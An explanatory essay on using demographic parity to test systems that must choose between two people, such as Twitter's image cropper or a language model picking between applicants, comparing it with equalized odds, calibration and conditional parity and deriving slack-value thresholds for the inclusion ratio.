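# Demographic parity as a fairness test for choices between two people

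## What demographic parity asks of a system that must choose between two people

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for systems that make decisions about people. A system satisfies it when people from different groups, such as men and women, have the same chance of being selected. The textbook examples are lending, hiring and university admissions, where each applicant gets a separate decision. The criterion works somewhat differently when a system must choose one of two candidates.

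When a website previews every photo in a frame of fixed shape, the frame may be too narrow to show two people standing some distance apart, so software has to pick which part of the photo appears. Until 2021, Twitter's software gave each point in the image a saliency score, a prediction of how much that point draws human eyes, and placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), an audit from inside the company, includes an example with two people on either side of a white gap, where a narrow enough frame shows only one of them.

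This is a forced choice, a decision in which the system includes exactly one of two people. The shape of the frame rules out showing both. The crop could land on the white gap and show neither, but that preview would be useless. A language model faces the same kind of choice when a recruiter pastes in two applications and tells it to name one applicant, though there the instruction forces the choice, not the shape of a frame.

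A system that must choose between two people can select one only by rejecting the other. Loan and parole decisions don't have this constraint. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, describe the usual setting as a sequence of people who come before a decision-maker, who judges each of them on what is known about that person. Releasing one prisoner need not change the next one's prospects. A parole board could in principle release everyone or no one, and either policy, though bad, would give every group the same rate. The board could also choose any policy in between. Similarly, a lender that approves too few people from one group can approve more of them without turning away anyone from the other.

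Some decisions fall between these two kinds. A university with 20 places cannot admit everyone either, and each offer leaves one fewer place for the other applicants. But nobody can usually say which applicant in a large pool missed out because of a particular offer, whereas with two candidates and one place, it is always the other candidate.

### Groups, rates and the formula

A group here is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race or gender, that ought not to affect their treatment. Technical papers call this characteristic a protected or sensitive attribute. A group's selection rate is the number of its members the system selects, divided by the number it considers. Demographic parity requires all groups to have the same selection rate. It is also called statistical parity. Another name is independence, because equal selection rates make the decision statistically independent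 of group membership.

In symbols, for two groups a and b:

P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1 | A = b)

R is the decision, which is 1 if the system selects the person and 0 if it does not. A is the person's group. P means probability, and the upright bar means "given that". The left side is the probability that the system selects a person, given that the person is in group a, and the right side is the same probability for group b. The formula has no term for how well qualified anyone is or how the system reached its decision.

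Google's *Fairness*, a unit of an online course, gives an example of ordinary selection. A university has 100 applicants, 80 from a majority group and 20 from a minority group. It admits 16 of the 80 and 4 of the 20. Both rates are 20%, so parity holds, even though four times as many majority students got in. Parity would also hold if the university admitted 8 and 2, or 40 and 10, because the criterion constrains only the difference between the rates, not their level.

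Suppose a cropper handles 100 photos, each showing one person from group a and one from group b. Demographic parity compares the two groups' inclusion rates. A group's inclusion rate is the share of these cross-group pairs in which the system chooses the person from that group. If the cropper keeps the person from a in 50 photos and the person from b in the other 50, both rates are 50% and parity holds. If it keeps the person from a in 60, the rates are 60% and 40%.

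A forced chooser can satisfy parity exactly in only one way, whereas the university had many. Each pair produces exactly one inclusion, so the two rates always add up to 100% and can be equal only if both are 50%. A gap also opens quickly. Starting from an even split, if five of the 100 choices go to a instead of b, the rates become 55% and 45%, ten percentage points apart.

The size of the groups also doesn't matter. In the university's case, equal rates meant very unequal numbers, 16 and 4. In a set of cross-group pairs, each group supplies one person to every pair, so equal rates mean equal numbers, even if group b makes up a twentieth of the people on the website. Pairs from within one group aren't counted. In a photo of two women, the software includes one woman and excludes the other whichever one it chooses, so the result doesn't show how it treats women compared with men.

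Yee and colleagues applied demographic parity to forced choices between two people. They interpreted P(R = 1 | A = a) as the probability that, given one person from each group, the model's most salient point falls on the person from group a. They reasoned that a model that must choose between two people should crop out members of each group at roughly equal rates.

Under that reading, the probability in a forced choice describes a pairing, whereas in a loan decision it describes a single applicant. The same person can be included in the frame beside one companion and left out beside another. A group's inclusion rate therefore always depends on the group it is compared with. For example, women may have one rate against men, and Black women may have a quite different rate against white women.

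Demographic parity can be measured only over many choices. In any single photo of two people, the cropper must pick one, so one person's share is 100% and the other's is 0%. In September 2020, Twitter users posted photos in which the cropper had chosen a lighter-skinned person over a darker-skinned one. Another user correctly objected that a single example could not establish a systematic pattern. For the same reason, one photo in which the cropper picks the darker-skinned person does not rule one out.

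### Equalized odds, calibration and individual fairness

Demographic parity has rivals, and three of them matter most for deciding when to use it.

Equalized odds requires that people with the same true outcome be selected at equal rates whatever their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) with cases like lending in mind. Among people who would repay a loan, each group should have the same approval rate, and likewise among people who would default. A system can satisfy demographic parity and still fail equalized odds, as the university in Google's example does. It admitted 20% of each group, or 16 of 80 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants. It admitted nobody unqualified, so its rates for unqualified applicants were equal. But 35 of the majority applicants and 15 of the minority applicants were qualified, so it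 admitted 46% of qualified majority students and only 27% of qualified minority students.

Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group. If a court's risk tool gives some defendants a 30% chance of rearrest, about 30% of the Black defendants and about 30% of the white defendants with that score should be rearrested.

Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes this exact by assuming a distance between any two people, fixed for the task at hand, that runs from 0 to 1. The two people's chances of each outcome may differ by no more than that distance. The paper considers systems that classify people one by one, but if the rule is applied to a choice between two very similar people, it requires something close to a coin toss. Suppose two applicants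 are only 0.02 apart. Since their chances of being chosen must add up to 1, one may have at most a 51% chance and the other must have at least 49%, whereas software that always takes the higher score gives them 100% and 0%.

The criteria also differ in what a tester has to know. To test demographic parity, a tester needs to know only whom the system chose and which groups the two people belong to. Testing equalized odds or calibration requires a true outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. Testing individual fairness requires a defensible measure of how alike two people are, which Dwork and colleagues count among the most challenging parts of their proposal.

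### Disparate impact in statistics and in law

The term "disparate impact" causes confusion because lawyers and computer scientists use it differently. In US law, it means unjustified harm to a group from a practice that is neutral on its face. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employment practice that excludes Black workers is illegal if the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Employers could still test applicants, but any test that controlled their decisions had to be a reasonable measure of job performance.

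Justification is thus part of the legal idea from the start. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, from a dispute over a transit authority's cutoff score, quotes the statute as amended in 1991, under which a practice with a disparate impact is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A comparison of selection rates can support the claim that a practice falls harder on one group, but it can't establish whether the employer has a good enough reason for the practice.

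Machine-learning papers often drop the second part. Yee and colleagues write that a cropper "has disparate impact" when the ratio of its inclusion rates falls too low, and they mean nothing more by the term. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the widely used software library Fairlearn, lists "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity, though it adds that the library's documentation tries to avoid legal terms. The guide explains that even violating the four-fifths rule, a numerical threshold from US employment regulation, does not by itself demonstrate illegal discrimination, since a court would still want a causal link and would look at the particulars of the case. The course text *Group Fairness Metrics* likewise warns that satisfying demographic parity does not directly imply compliance with the law.

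The photo cropper can have a large disparate impact in the statistical sense, but the employment statute doesn't apply because cropping photos isn't an employment decision. If an employer lets a language model choose between applicants, the gap in selection rates could become evidence in a lawsuit.

It is now unclear how much American authorities will use such evidence. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission has taken a similar position, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, arguing that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and in effect push companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised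 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment statute, sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. These changes do not alter the statistical criterion. A cropper that keeps one group in 60 photos out of 100 still has a 60% inclusion rate for that group, and its owner may want to know this for reasons unrelated to litigation.

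### The steps of the test

To use demographic parity as a test of a forced chooser, someone has to do more than compare two percentages. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Decide whether parity is the right criterion for the choice. It may not be if one of the two people has a stronger claim, that is, a relevant reason such as qualification or need for including that person rather than the other.
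2. Write the comparison as an inclusion ratio, one group's inclusion rate divided by the other's, which equals 1 at exact parity.
3. Set the slack value, written ε, which fixes how far below 1 the ratio may fall before the system fails.
4. Collect cross-group pairs, run the system on them and count its choices, with enough pairs to tell a real gap from chance.
5. If the system passes, look for harms that equal rates would not reveal, such as a demeaning depiction of the people it includes.
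6. If it fails, find out where the gap comes from, and then change the system or take the choice away from it.

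## Deciding whether demographic parity is the right criterion

Whether demographic parity suits a forced choice between two people depends mainly on whether one of them should be chosen over the other. If a photo of two friends at either end of a bench has to be cropped to show only one, neither should be favored. Yee and colleagues start from the premise that the model has no "ideal" solution when no crop can include both people.

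Equalized odds and calibration both require a true outcome, so they can't be applied when there is no correct choice. With a loan, the borrower eventually repays or defaults. But nothing that happens after a cropped photo is posted will show which person should have been kept, so collecting more photos would not help. A tester could define an outcome by asking viewers whom they would rather see, but the test would then treat any preference the viewers have for lighter skin as correct. Twitter's saliency model already ran a similar risk, because it learned from records of where people look.

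Demographic parity can be measured without outcome data. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, connect this to the criterion's wide use in legal and professional frameworks. One of their examples is a Dutch framework for assessing profiling systems that select people for investigation, where nobody learns the truth about the people who weren't selected.

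The reason to want parity is that the cropper must leave someone out, not that a tester can compute it. A person left out of one photo has little to complain about, since the only alternative was to leave out the other person, who would have had the same complaint. But if the cropper leaves out the darker-skinned person in most photos, darker-skinned people do have a complaint, because their claim to be included is no weaker than anyone else's. Yee and colleagues add that roughly equal rates limit the harm of under-representation.

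*Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan) supports parity with an everyday analogy. A parent has one toy and two children who have behaved about equally well. Making them take turns seems fairer than giving the toy to whichever child behaved slightly better. The analogy is imperfect because each child gets the toy half the time, while parity balances outcomes only between groups. A man cropped out of his own photo isn't compensated when the cropper keeps another member of his group in someone else's. The argument for parity is therefore strongest where repeated exclusion harms the whole group, as it may when previews keep showing one kind of face, and weakest where the loss falls only on the individual.

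### What parity assumes about the groups

So far nobody has had a better claim than anybody else. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) sets out what a defender of parity has to assume when some people may have better claims than others. It separates the qualities that a decision-maker would like to judge, which it calls the construct space, from the evidence about those qualities, which it calls the observed space. For example, a college might want students with grit, but it can't observe grit directly and has to rely on a survey score.

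Friedler and colleagues describe two worldviews. In the first, "what you see is what you get", the evidence closely tracks the qualities being judged. In the second, "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of those qualities, whatever the evidence suggests. An admissions office that believes the groups are equal will blame a gap in SAT scores on the test. Research cited by Friedler and colleagues gives this explanation some support, since it shows that the verbal questions work differently for Black test-takers.

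Friedler and colleagues' main proof in favor of parity assumes that "we're all equal". If the groups are alike in the construct space, a procedure that gives them nearly the same decisions is non-discriminatory, meaning roughly that it does not distort the differences between groups more than the differences within them. Without the assumption, the proof fails. If one group is better at the task, equal decisions treat its members the same as less able members of the other group, which Friedler and colleagues count as discrimination against the better group. Nobody can observe the construct space, so data alone can't settle which worldview is right. Friedler and colleagues also allow an office to adopt "we're all equal" as a policy. The office may accept that the groups now differ but still treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such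 as the quality of their schools.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, think this treats two different situations as one. In an example from Reuben Binns, women have worse credit histories than men. One possible explanation is that lenders let men pay late but hold women to the deadline. In that case women are just as good at repaying and the records are misleading, which is measurement bias. Another is that women are more often single parents and really do find it harder to repay. In that case the records are accurate, and any unfairness happened earlier. Hertweck and colleagues call this "life's bias", meaning whatever turns equal potential at birth into unequal ability. They don't think all of it is unjust, since some of it reflects people's own choices.

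This suggests that parity is the right criterion if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the gap between them comes from measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Hertweck and colleagues argue that these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

To show that injustice is not enough to justify parity, they imagine a severe disorder that begins in the womb. Every group has the same innate risk, but pollution raises it, and discrimination has pushed the mothers of one group into polluted neighborhoods. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with monthly migraines for life. A perfectly accurate predictor would assign the therapy more often to that group, so it would violate parity. Yet nobody has reason to want a different decision, because the children who would have fallen ill get the therapy and the others avoid the migraines. Enforcing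 parity would require at least one wrong diagnosis, which would harm someone.

To show that injustice isn't necessary for parity to matter either, Hertweck and colleagues imagine rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because each has a mild, innocent preference for living among its own members. A drone is more likely to save someone in the city, so a system that maximizes rescues might give city people ten times the chance of survival. Hertweck and colleagues think there is good reason to want parity here, since everyone needs saving equally and nobody should drown for living in a suburb. They would accept a compromise between equal chances and saving the most lives.

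They concede that the drone case is less secure than the therapy case. It is more useful for forced choices, though, because drones are scarce and the therapy is not. In the therapy case, every person gets the decision that is best for them, so nobody can object. But in a forced choice between two people who both want to be included, whoever loses would have preferred the other decision, and the only way to answer their objection is to compare the two claims.

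### When one person has the stronger claim

Suppose a system chooses between an applicant from group a and an applicant from group b in each of 100 pairs. The applicant from b has the stronger claim in 60 pairs, and the applicant from a has it in the other 40. If the system always chooses correctly, it includes a 40 times and b 60 times, so its inclusion ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. With a slack value of 0.2, a system fails demographic parity if its ratio is 0.8 or below, so this one fails even though all its choices are correct.

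It has to make some mistakes to pass. If it reverses four of its correct choices for b, the split becomes 44 to 56 and the ratio 0.79, which still fails. Reversing five gives 45 to 55 and a ratio of 0.82, which passes. Exact parity requires ten reversals. Each reversal makes the person with the stronger claim lose to the person with the weaker one. A lender could close its gap by making some bad loans, but here the loss always falls on another applicant.

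Exact parity also doesn't guarantee that only ten choices are wrong. A coin toss would split the places about evenly too, but it would get about 50 of the 100 choices wrong. A perverse system could get 90 wrong by choosing b in all 40 pairs where a has the stronger claim, and a in 50 of the other 60. All three systems have a ratio of 1, or close to it.

Hardt and colleagues made both of these complaints about lending. A lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match, and it may do this unintentionally when it has little data about one group. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, and they argue that such a predictor can hardly count as discriminatory. In a blog post that Foulds and Pan quote, Hardt calls any paper that adopts parity as a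 general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed", but allows that parity is reasonable for some applications. A forced choice where neither person has a stronger claim seems to be a good candidate, but the 60/40 case isn't.

### The conflict with equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a replacement for parity, and in most cases a system can't satisfy both. Bargh and colleagues show why with a short piece of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the good outcome, such as repaying a mortgage. Let T be the share of those people whom the system selects, and F the share it selects of everyone else in the group. The group's selection rate is then

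pT + (1 − p)F

Under equalized odds, T is the same for both groups, and so is F. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

(p_a − p_b)(T − F)

Parity requires this to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or T equals F. If T equals F, the system is as likely to select someone who won't repay as someone who will, so it does no better than choosing at random.

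Their invented mortgage data illustrate the conflict. Of 6,000 experienced workers, a third repay on time, and of 2,000 young workers, a tenth do. A system that selects 70% of those who will repay and 30% of those who won't, in both groups, satisfies equalized odds, but it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. To satisfy demographic parity by selecting 30% of each group, while still finding 70% of the good payers, it must select 26% of the young workers who won't repay and only 10% of the experienced ones who won't. The remaining option, selecting 30% of everybody at random, satisfies both criteria but is useless to the bank because it ignores who is likely to repay.

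These formulas apply to people whom a system judges separately. In a pair, what matters is which person has the stronger claim. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) adapts equalized odds to pairs using a measure called pairwise accuracy. Among the cross-group pairs in which the person from a has the stronger claim, the accuracy for a is the share in which the system chooses that person. The accuracy for b is defined in the same way, and the pairwise version of equalized odds requires the two accuracies to be equal.

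A restaurant ranking for students who want cheap food illustrates how the pairwise version of equalized odds differs from parity. Parity requires that French restaurants rank above Mexican ones as often as the reverse. Pairwise equalized odds requires that a cheap French restaurant outrank an expensive Mexican one as often as a cheap Mexican restaurant outranks an expensive French one. In a pair, wrongly rejecting the person from a is the same mistake as wrongly choosing the person from b, so the pairwise version needs only one accuracy per group, whereas separate decisions require both T and F.

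Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, explain why a tester should look at cross-group pairs separately. Suppose a system ranks six items, three from group A and three from group B. In one case, the user wants an A item, which the system ranks fourth, below two A items and one B item. In another, the user wants a B item, which the system ranks fourth, below all three A items. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, because the wanted item ranks above two of the other five. But the A item ranks above two of the three B items, while the B item ranks above none of the A items.

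Beutel and colleagues applied the measure to a large working recommender system, found a substantial gap between groups, and then narrowed it. They treated the item the user clicked as the correct choice. To keep the system's own ranking from influencing the clicks, they showed some users two randomly chosen items in random order, in the second and third positions. Someone testing a hiring system has no comparably convenient way to tell which choice was correct.

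In the 60/40 example, perfect choices are 100% accurate for both groups, so they satisfy pairwise equalized odds, but they fail parity. Overturning ten choices achieves parity but lowers accuracy for b to 83%, while accuracy for a stays at 100%. As before, a system that is equally accurate for both groups has an inclusion ratio of 1 only if each group has the stronger claim in half the pairs, or if the system is right only half the time.

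The table shows what happens to the ratio, in the 60/40 example, as an evenly accurate system gets worse.

| Accuracy for both groups | a included | b included | Inclusion ratio | Result at a slack of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 60 | 0.67 | fails |
| 90% | 42 | 58 | 0.72 | fails |
| 80% | 44 | 56 | 0.79 | fails |
| 75% | 45 | 55 | 0.82 | passes |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | passes |

The system passes the demographic parity test only when its accuracy is below about 78%. Anyone who used parity here to choose between two products, each equally accurate across groups, would prefer the one that makes more mistakes.

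### The conflict with calibration

A forced choice amounts to a score with two values, chosen and not chosen. For that score to be calibrated, the people chosen from group a must have had the stronger claim at the same rate as those chosen from group b.

Call that share u, and suppose that parity also holds, so that each group wins 50 of the 100 pairs. Then a had the stronger claim in 50u of the pairs it won and in 50(1 − u) of the pairs it lost. These add up to 50 whatever u is. But in the example, a had the stronger claim in only 40 pairs, so no system can satisfy both requirements. They are compatible only when the two groups have the stronger claim equally often. Choosing at random reconciled parity with equalized odds, but it doesn't reconcile parity with this requirement. With a coin toss, about 40% of the winners from a would have had the stronger claim, against 60% of the winners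 from b. With ten overturned choices, the figures are 80% and 100%. An employer who knew this would have a reason to trust the system's choices less when they favored a, even though parity was supposed to help a.

The conflict is less strict for the scores behind the choices. Suppose a system's perfectly calibrated estimates give b a 90% chance of having the stronger claim in 50 of the pairs and a 30% chance in the other 50. On average, b then has the stronger claim in 60 pairs, as in the example. If the system always chooses the person more likely to have the stronger claim, it picks b in the first 50 pairs and a in the rest, so parity holds. But this depends on how the estimates are distributed. The estimates themselves can't be the same for both groups, because calibrated estimates must average 60% for b and 40% for a.

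Hertweck and colleagues note that, outside highly constrained cases, a system can satisfy only one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, so someone who rejects parity must still choose between the other two.

### Biased measures of merit

Both objections assume that the 60 and the 40 are accurate. Those numbers come from a measure such as an exam, a supervisor's rating or a criminal record, and the measure may favor one group. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example in which the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. That group then has a higher recorded rate of reoffending even if the true rates are equal, and a model trained on the records will probably recommend longer sentences for the group's members.

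Foulds and Pan describe how St George's, a London medical school, developed a program in the late 1970s and early 1980s to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's. The program copied the panel and so gave women and racial minorities a lower chance of an interview. A tester who took the panel's decisions as the true outcome would have found the program very accurate. Calibration has the same weakness. It permits unequal results where base rates differ, and *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) treats this as appropriate only if one believes the data closely match reality.

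Perhaps the claims in the example really divide 50 to 50, and a biased measure has wrongly given ten of a's pairs to b. Overturning those ten choices would then correct the error, but the system has to know which ten they are. If it picks ten at random from b's 60 wins, it will on average correct fewer than two bad choices and spoil more than eight good ones. The totals will look right, even though more people will have lost unfairly than before. The system can do better if the measure marks down everyone in a by the same amount. The wronged applicants are then those who lost most narrowly, so the system should overturn b's ten closest wins. But a tester would need some reason to think the bias was that uniform.

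Often nobody knows whether a gap is unfair. Foulds and Pan argue that if a gap is at least as likely to be unfair as fair, it is better to reduce it. Reducing a fair gap harms the advantaged group, while leaving an unfair one harms the disadvantaged group, which is less able to bear it. They would do this only when the change reduces accuracy little, there is no evidence of a legitimate explanation, and no other remedy fits the case better. Their argument is reasonable for groups but weaker for forced choices, where the harm falls on one identifiable applicant whose only advantage may be belonging to group b.

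### Parity among matched pairs

A tester need not accept or reject a measure of merit wholesale. Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. In mortgage lending, for example, the tester might compare applicants with the same income. For a legitimate factor L, the requirement is

P(R = 1 | A = a, L = l) = P(R = 1 | A = b, L = l)

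for every value l that occurs in both groups, as *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) specifies. It traces the idea to work by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders in 2013 and by Corbett-Davies and colleagues in 2017. The idea is more general than it looks. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) points out that equalized odds is also a form of conditional parity, with the true outcome as the factor.

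The best-known illustration is graduate admission at Berkeley in the fall of 1973, which Foulds and Pan recount. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, yet more than half of its departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. Comparing applicants within each department removes the misleading part of the gap. But anyone who relies on that comparison also assumes that applicants chose their departments free of unfair pressure, which can't be checked from admissions figures.

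For a forced choice, the tester keeps only the cross-group pairs in which both people have the same value of the factor. This answers the 60/40 objection. If only experience matters and both applicants have five years of it, neither has the stronger claim. Hiring then resembles cropping, and the original argument for parity applies.

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) concludes that conditional parity works best when people's claims depend on exactly one measurable attribute, because every added attribute shrinks the groups that a tester can compare. Claims usually depend on more than one. If a tester matches on four independent attributes, each with three equally common levels, two random people agree on all four about once in 81 times, so 10,000 pairs yield only about 123 matches. Testers who can write the applications themselves avoid this problem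 because they can make as many matching pairs as they like.

Somebody also has to decide which factors are legitimate. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a factor qualifies if ethics, the law or both can justify it. European law has a similar idea. As Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues explain in *Fairness in AI* (2024), a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage may stand if it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. Matching on a biased rating puts the bias back, and an employer who wants to hide a gap can keep adding factors until it disappears. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns of this kind of gaming and recommends leaving the choice of factors to domain experts or legal officers. That isn't always practical. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) gives the same advice about a related measure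 but says its own factors were chosen arbitrarily, for lack of access to such experts.

### Cropping, hiring and triage

A tester can first ask whether the choice should depend on the two people's claims. If it shouldn't, parity is the right criterion. If it should, the tester needs to know whether some measure of those claims works equally well for both groups. If one does, pairwise accuracy is the better test, and an unequal inclusion ratio may show only that the groups' claims differ. If only part of the measure is trustworthy, the tester can require parity among pairs that match on that part. If none of it is, and the tester has good reason to suspect that the gap is unfair, plain parity is a defensible fallback.

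Demographic parity is usually the right criterion for cropping, because in most photos of two people, neither has a stronger claim to appear in the preview. A tester should exclude exceptions, such as a photo at the top of an article about one of the two, before counting.

In hiring, one applicant often has a stronger claim, so plain parity is hard to defend as the main test. But pairwise accuracy is hard to compute, because an employer who fills one job from two applicants sees only how the person hired performs. Old hiring decisions are a poor substitute for the missing performance data, as the St George's program showed. That leaves parity among matched pairs, which suits language models well because a tester can give the model two equally strong applications and vary only the group that each name suggests.

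Medical triage is the hardest of the three cases. When two patients need the last intensive-care bed, one usually has a stronger claim, but doctors must first decide whether that claim rests on need or on the chance of survival. If it rests on need, the bed should go to the sicker patient. If injustice has made one group sicker, that group should then get more than half of the beds, and enforcing parity would take beds away from the people the injustice harmed. If the claim rests on the chance of survival, the same people will repeatedly lose out because their general health is worse. This is close to the drone case, and the reasoning of Hertweck and colleagues suggests giving parity some weight there, even if somewhat fewer patients survive. Doctors can avoid that trade-off only when two patients match in both need and prospects. Parity is then the right test, because neither patient has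 a stronger medical claim, and a lottery would satisfy it on average.

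## Writing the ratio test with a slack value

A tester who has chosen parity still needs a pass mark, because no real system will split its choices exactly evenly. Even a fair coin tossed 1,000 times lands heads exactly 500 times only about once in 40 tries. Yee and colleagues therefore allow some slack. In their test, a system fails for group a, compared with group b, if

P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

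Both probabilities are inclusion rates over the same cross-group pairs, so the left side is the inclusion ratio. A cropper that includes *a* in 40 of 100 pairs has a ratio of 0.67, so it fails at a slack of 0.2 but would pass at 0.4. Yee and colleagues don't give ε a value, but a common choice is 0.2, which comes from the four-fifths rule.

Their inequality closely resembles one that researchers use for ordinary selection. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, defines passing as a ratio of at least 1 − ε, whereas their inequality defines failing. The two tests disagree only when the ratio equals 1 − ε. For example, a system that splits 900 pairs 400 to 500 has a ratio of exactly 0.8, so at a slack of 0.2 it passes the textbook's test but fails the one for croppers.

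### Running the test in both directions

The inequality protects only group a. If the cropper includes a in 60 pairs and b in 40, the ratio is 1.5 and the cropper passes at any slack, although b now does as badly as a did before. Yee and colleagues note that a tester can swap the groups. The ratio is then 40/60 again, and the cropper fails.

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, require that neither group's rate be less than δ times the other's, where δ is 0.8 under the four-fifths rule. Checking that the smaller rate divided by the larger one is at least δ tests the same requirement in a single step.

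A tester can also use one ratio with both a lower and an upper limit, but the upper limit must be 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.25 at a slack of 0.2. If the upper limit were 1 + ε, or 1.2, a system that included a in 55 pairs and b in 45 would fail with a ratio of 1.22, but a system with those counts swapped would pass with a ratio of 0.82.

The symbol ε can also mislead, because its meaning varies. *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021) describes a software package that accepts ratios between ε and 1/ε. There ε is the boundary itself, 0.8 by default, whereas in the cropping test it is the distance from 1. Anyone who used 0.8 as the slack in the cropping test would fail a system only at a ratio of 0.2 or below, so a cropper that included group a in only 17 of 100 pairs would pass.

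### More than two groups

With several groups, the tester compares every pair. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs for k groups, and each pair gives two inequalities, one in each direction. Yee and colleagues had four subgroups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men), which make six pairs and twelve inequalities. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, used ten combinations of race and gender, which make 45 pairs. They made ten versions of a photo by editing the face, then asked AI models to choose between two versions at a time, for example by saying which person appeared to earn more.

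Even in ordinary selection, comparing each group only with the one that the tester names as privileged, as Wiśniewski and Biecek's package does, can miss a gap between two other groups. If the privileged group's rate is 40% and two others have rates of 34% and 48%, their ratios to it are 0.85 and 1.2, both within the limits. But the ratio between those two groups is 34/48, or 0.71, which is below the lower limit.

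In a forced choice, a group has no single rate to compare, because its rate depends on which group it is paired with. Suppose the system prefers a to b in 60% of their pairs, b to c in 60%, and c to a in 60%. If all three groups meet equally often, each is preferred in half of its cross-group pairs. Yet the ratio for each pair of groups is 0.67.

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of parity for rankings. The chance that a member of group i outranks a member of group j must equal the same number, κ, for any two groups i and j. Their definition doesn't specify κ, but leaving ties aside, it must be one half, because the chance that j outranks i is 1 − κ, which must also equal κ.

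### When the two rates add up to 100%

The ratio test becomes simpler in a forced choice because each pair includes exactly one person. If p is the inclusion rate for a, the rate for b is 1 − p, and the inclusion ratio is

p / (1 − p)

The system fails for a when this is at most 1 − ε. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives p ≤ (1 − ε)(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives p(2 − ε) ≤ 1 − ε, so the system fails when

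p ≤ (1 − ε) / (2 − ε)

At that boundary, b's rate is 1/(2 − ε), and the gap between the two rates is ε/(2 − ε). The table gives the results for three slack values.

| Slack value ε | Ratio at which the system fails | Inclusion rate for a | Inclusion rate for b | Gap between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 11.1 points |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 5.3 points |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.487 | 0.513 | 2.6 points |

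The gap allowed is always slightly more than half the slack. A slack of 0.2 allows a gap of about 11 percentage points, not 20. To pass in both directions at that slack, the system has to keep a's rate between 44.4% and 55.6%.

Because one number now determines both rates, two familiar problems with ratio tests disappear. One is that a ratio and a difference can give opposite verdicts. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a court's risk tool that wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high-risk. The difference is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5. A lender that approves 50% of one group and 45% of another has a difference of five percentage points and a ratio of 0.9, so it is worse than the risk tool by difference but better by ratio.

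Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five research teams why they had chosen one or the other. All five had used the difference simply because earlier papers had.

In a forced choice, this decision matters much less. Yeh and colleagues prove that the ratio's shortfall from 1 equals the difference between the rates divided by the larger rate. In ordinary selection, the larger rate can be almost anything, so the same difference can go with a small shortfall or a large one. In a forced choice with a difference of d, the larger rate must be (1 + d)/2, so the shortfall is

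2d / (1 + d)

This rises whenever d rises, so the ratio and the difference always rank forced choosers in the same order. A one-point difference always means 50.5% against 49.5%, a ratio of 0.98. A tester can report whichever measure is easier to explain but has to convert the slack value to match. For example, allowing a ten-point difference is the same as setting ε at about 0.18.

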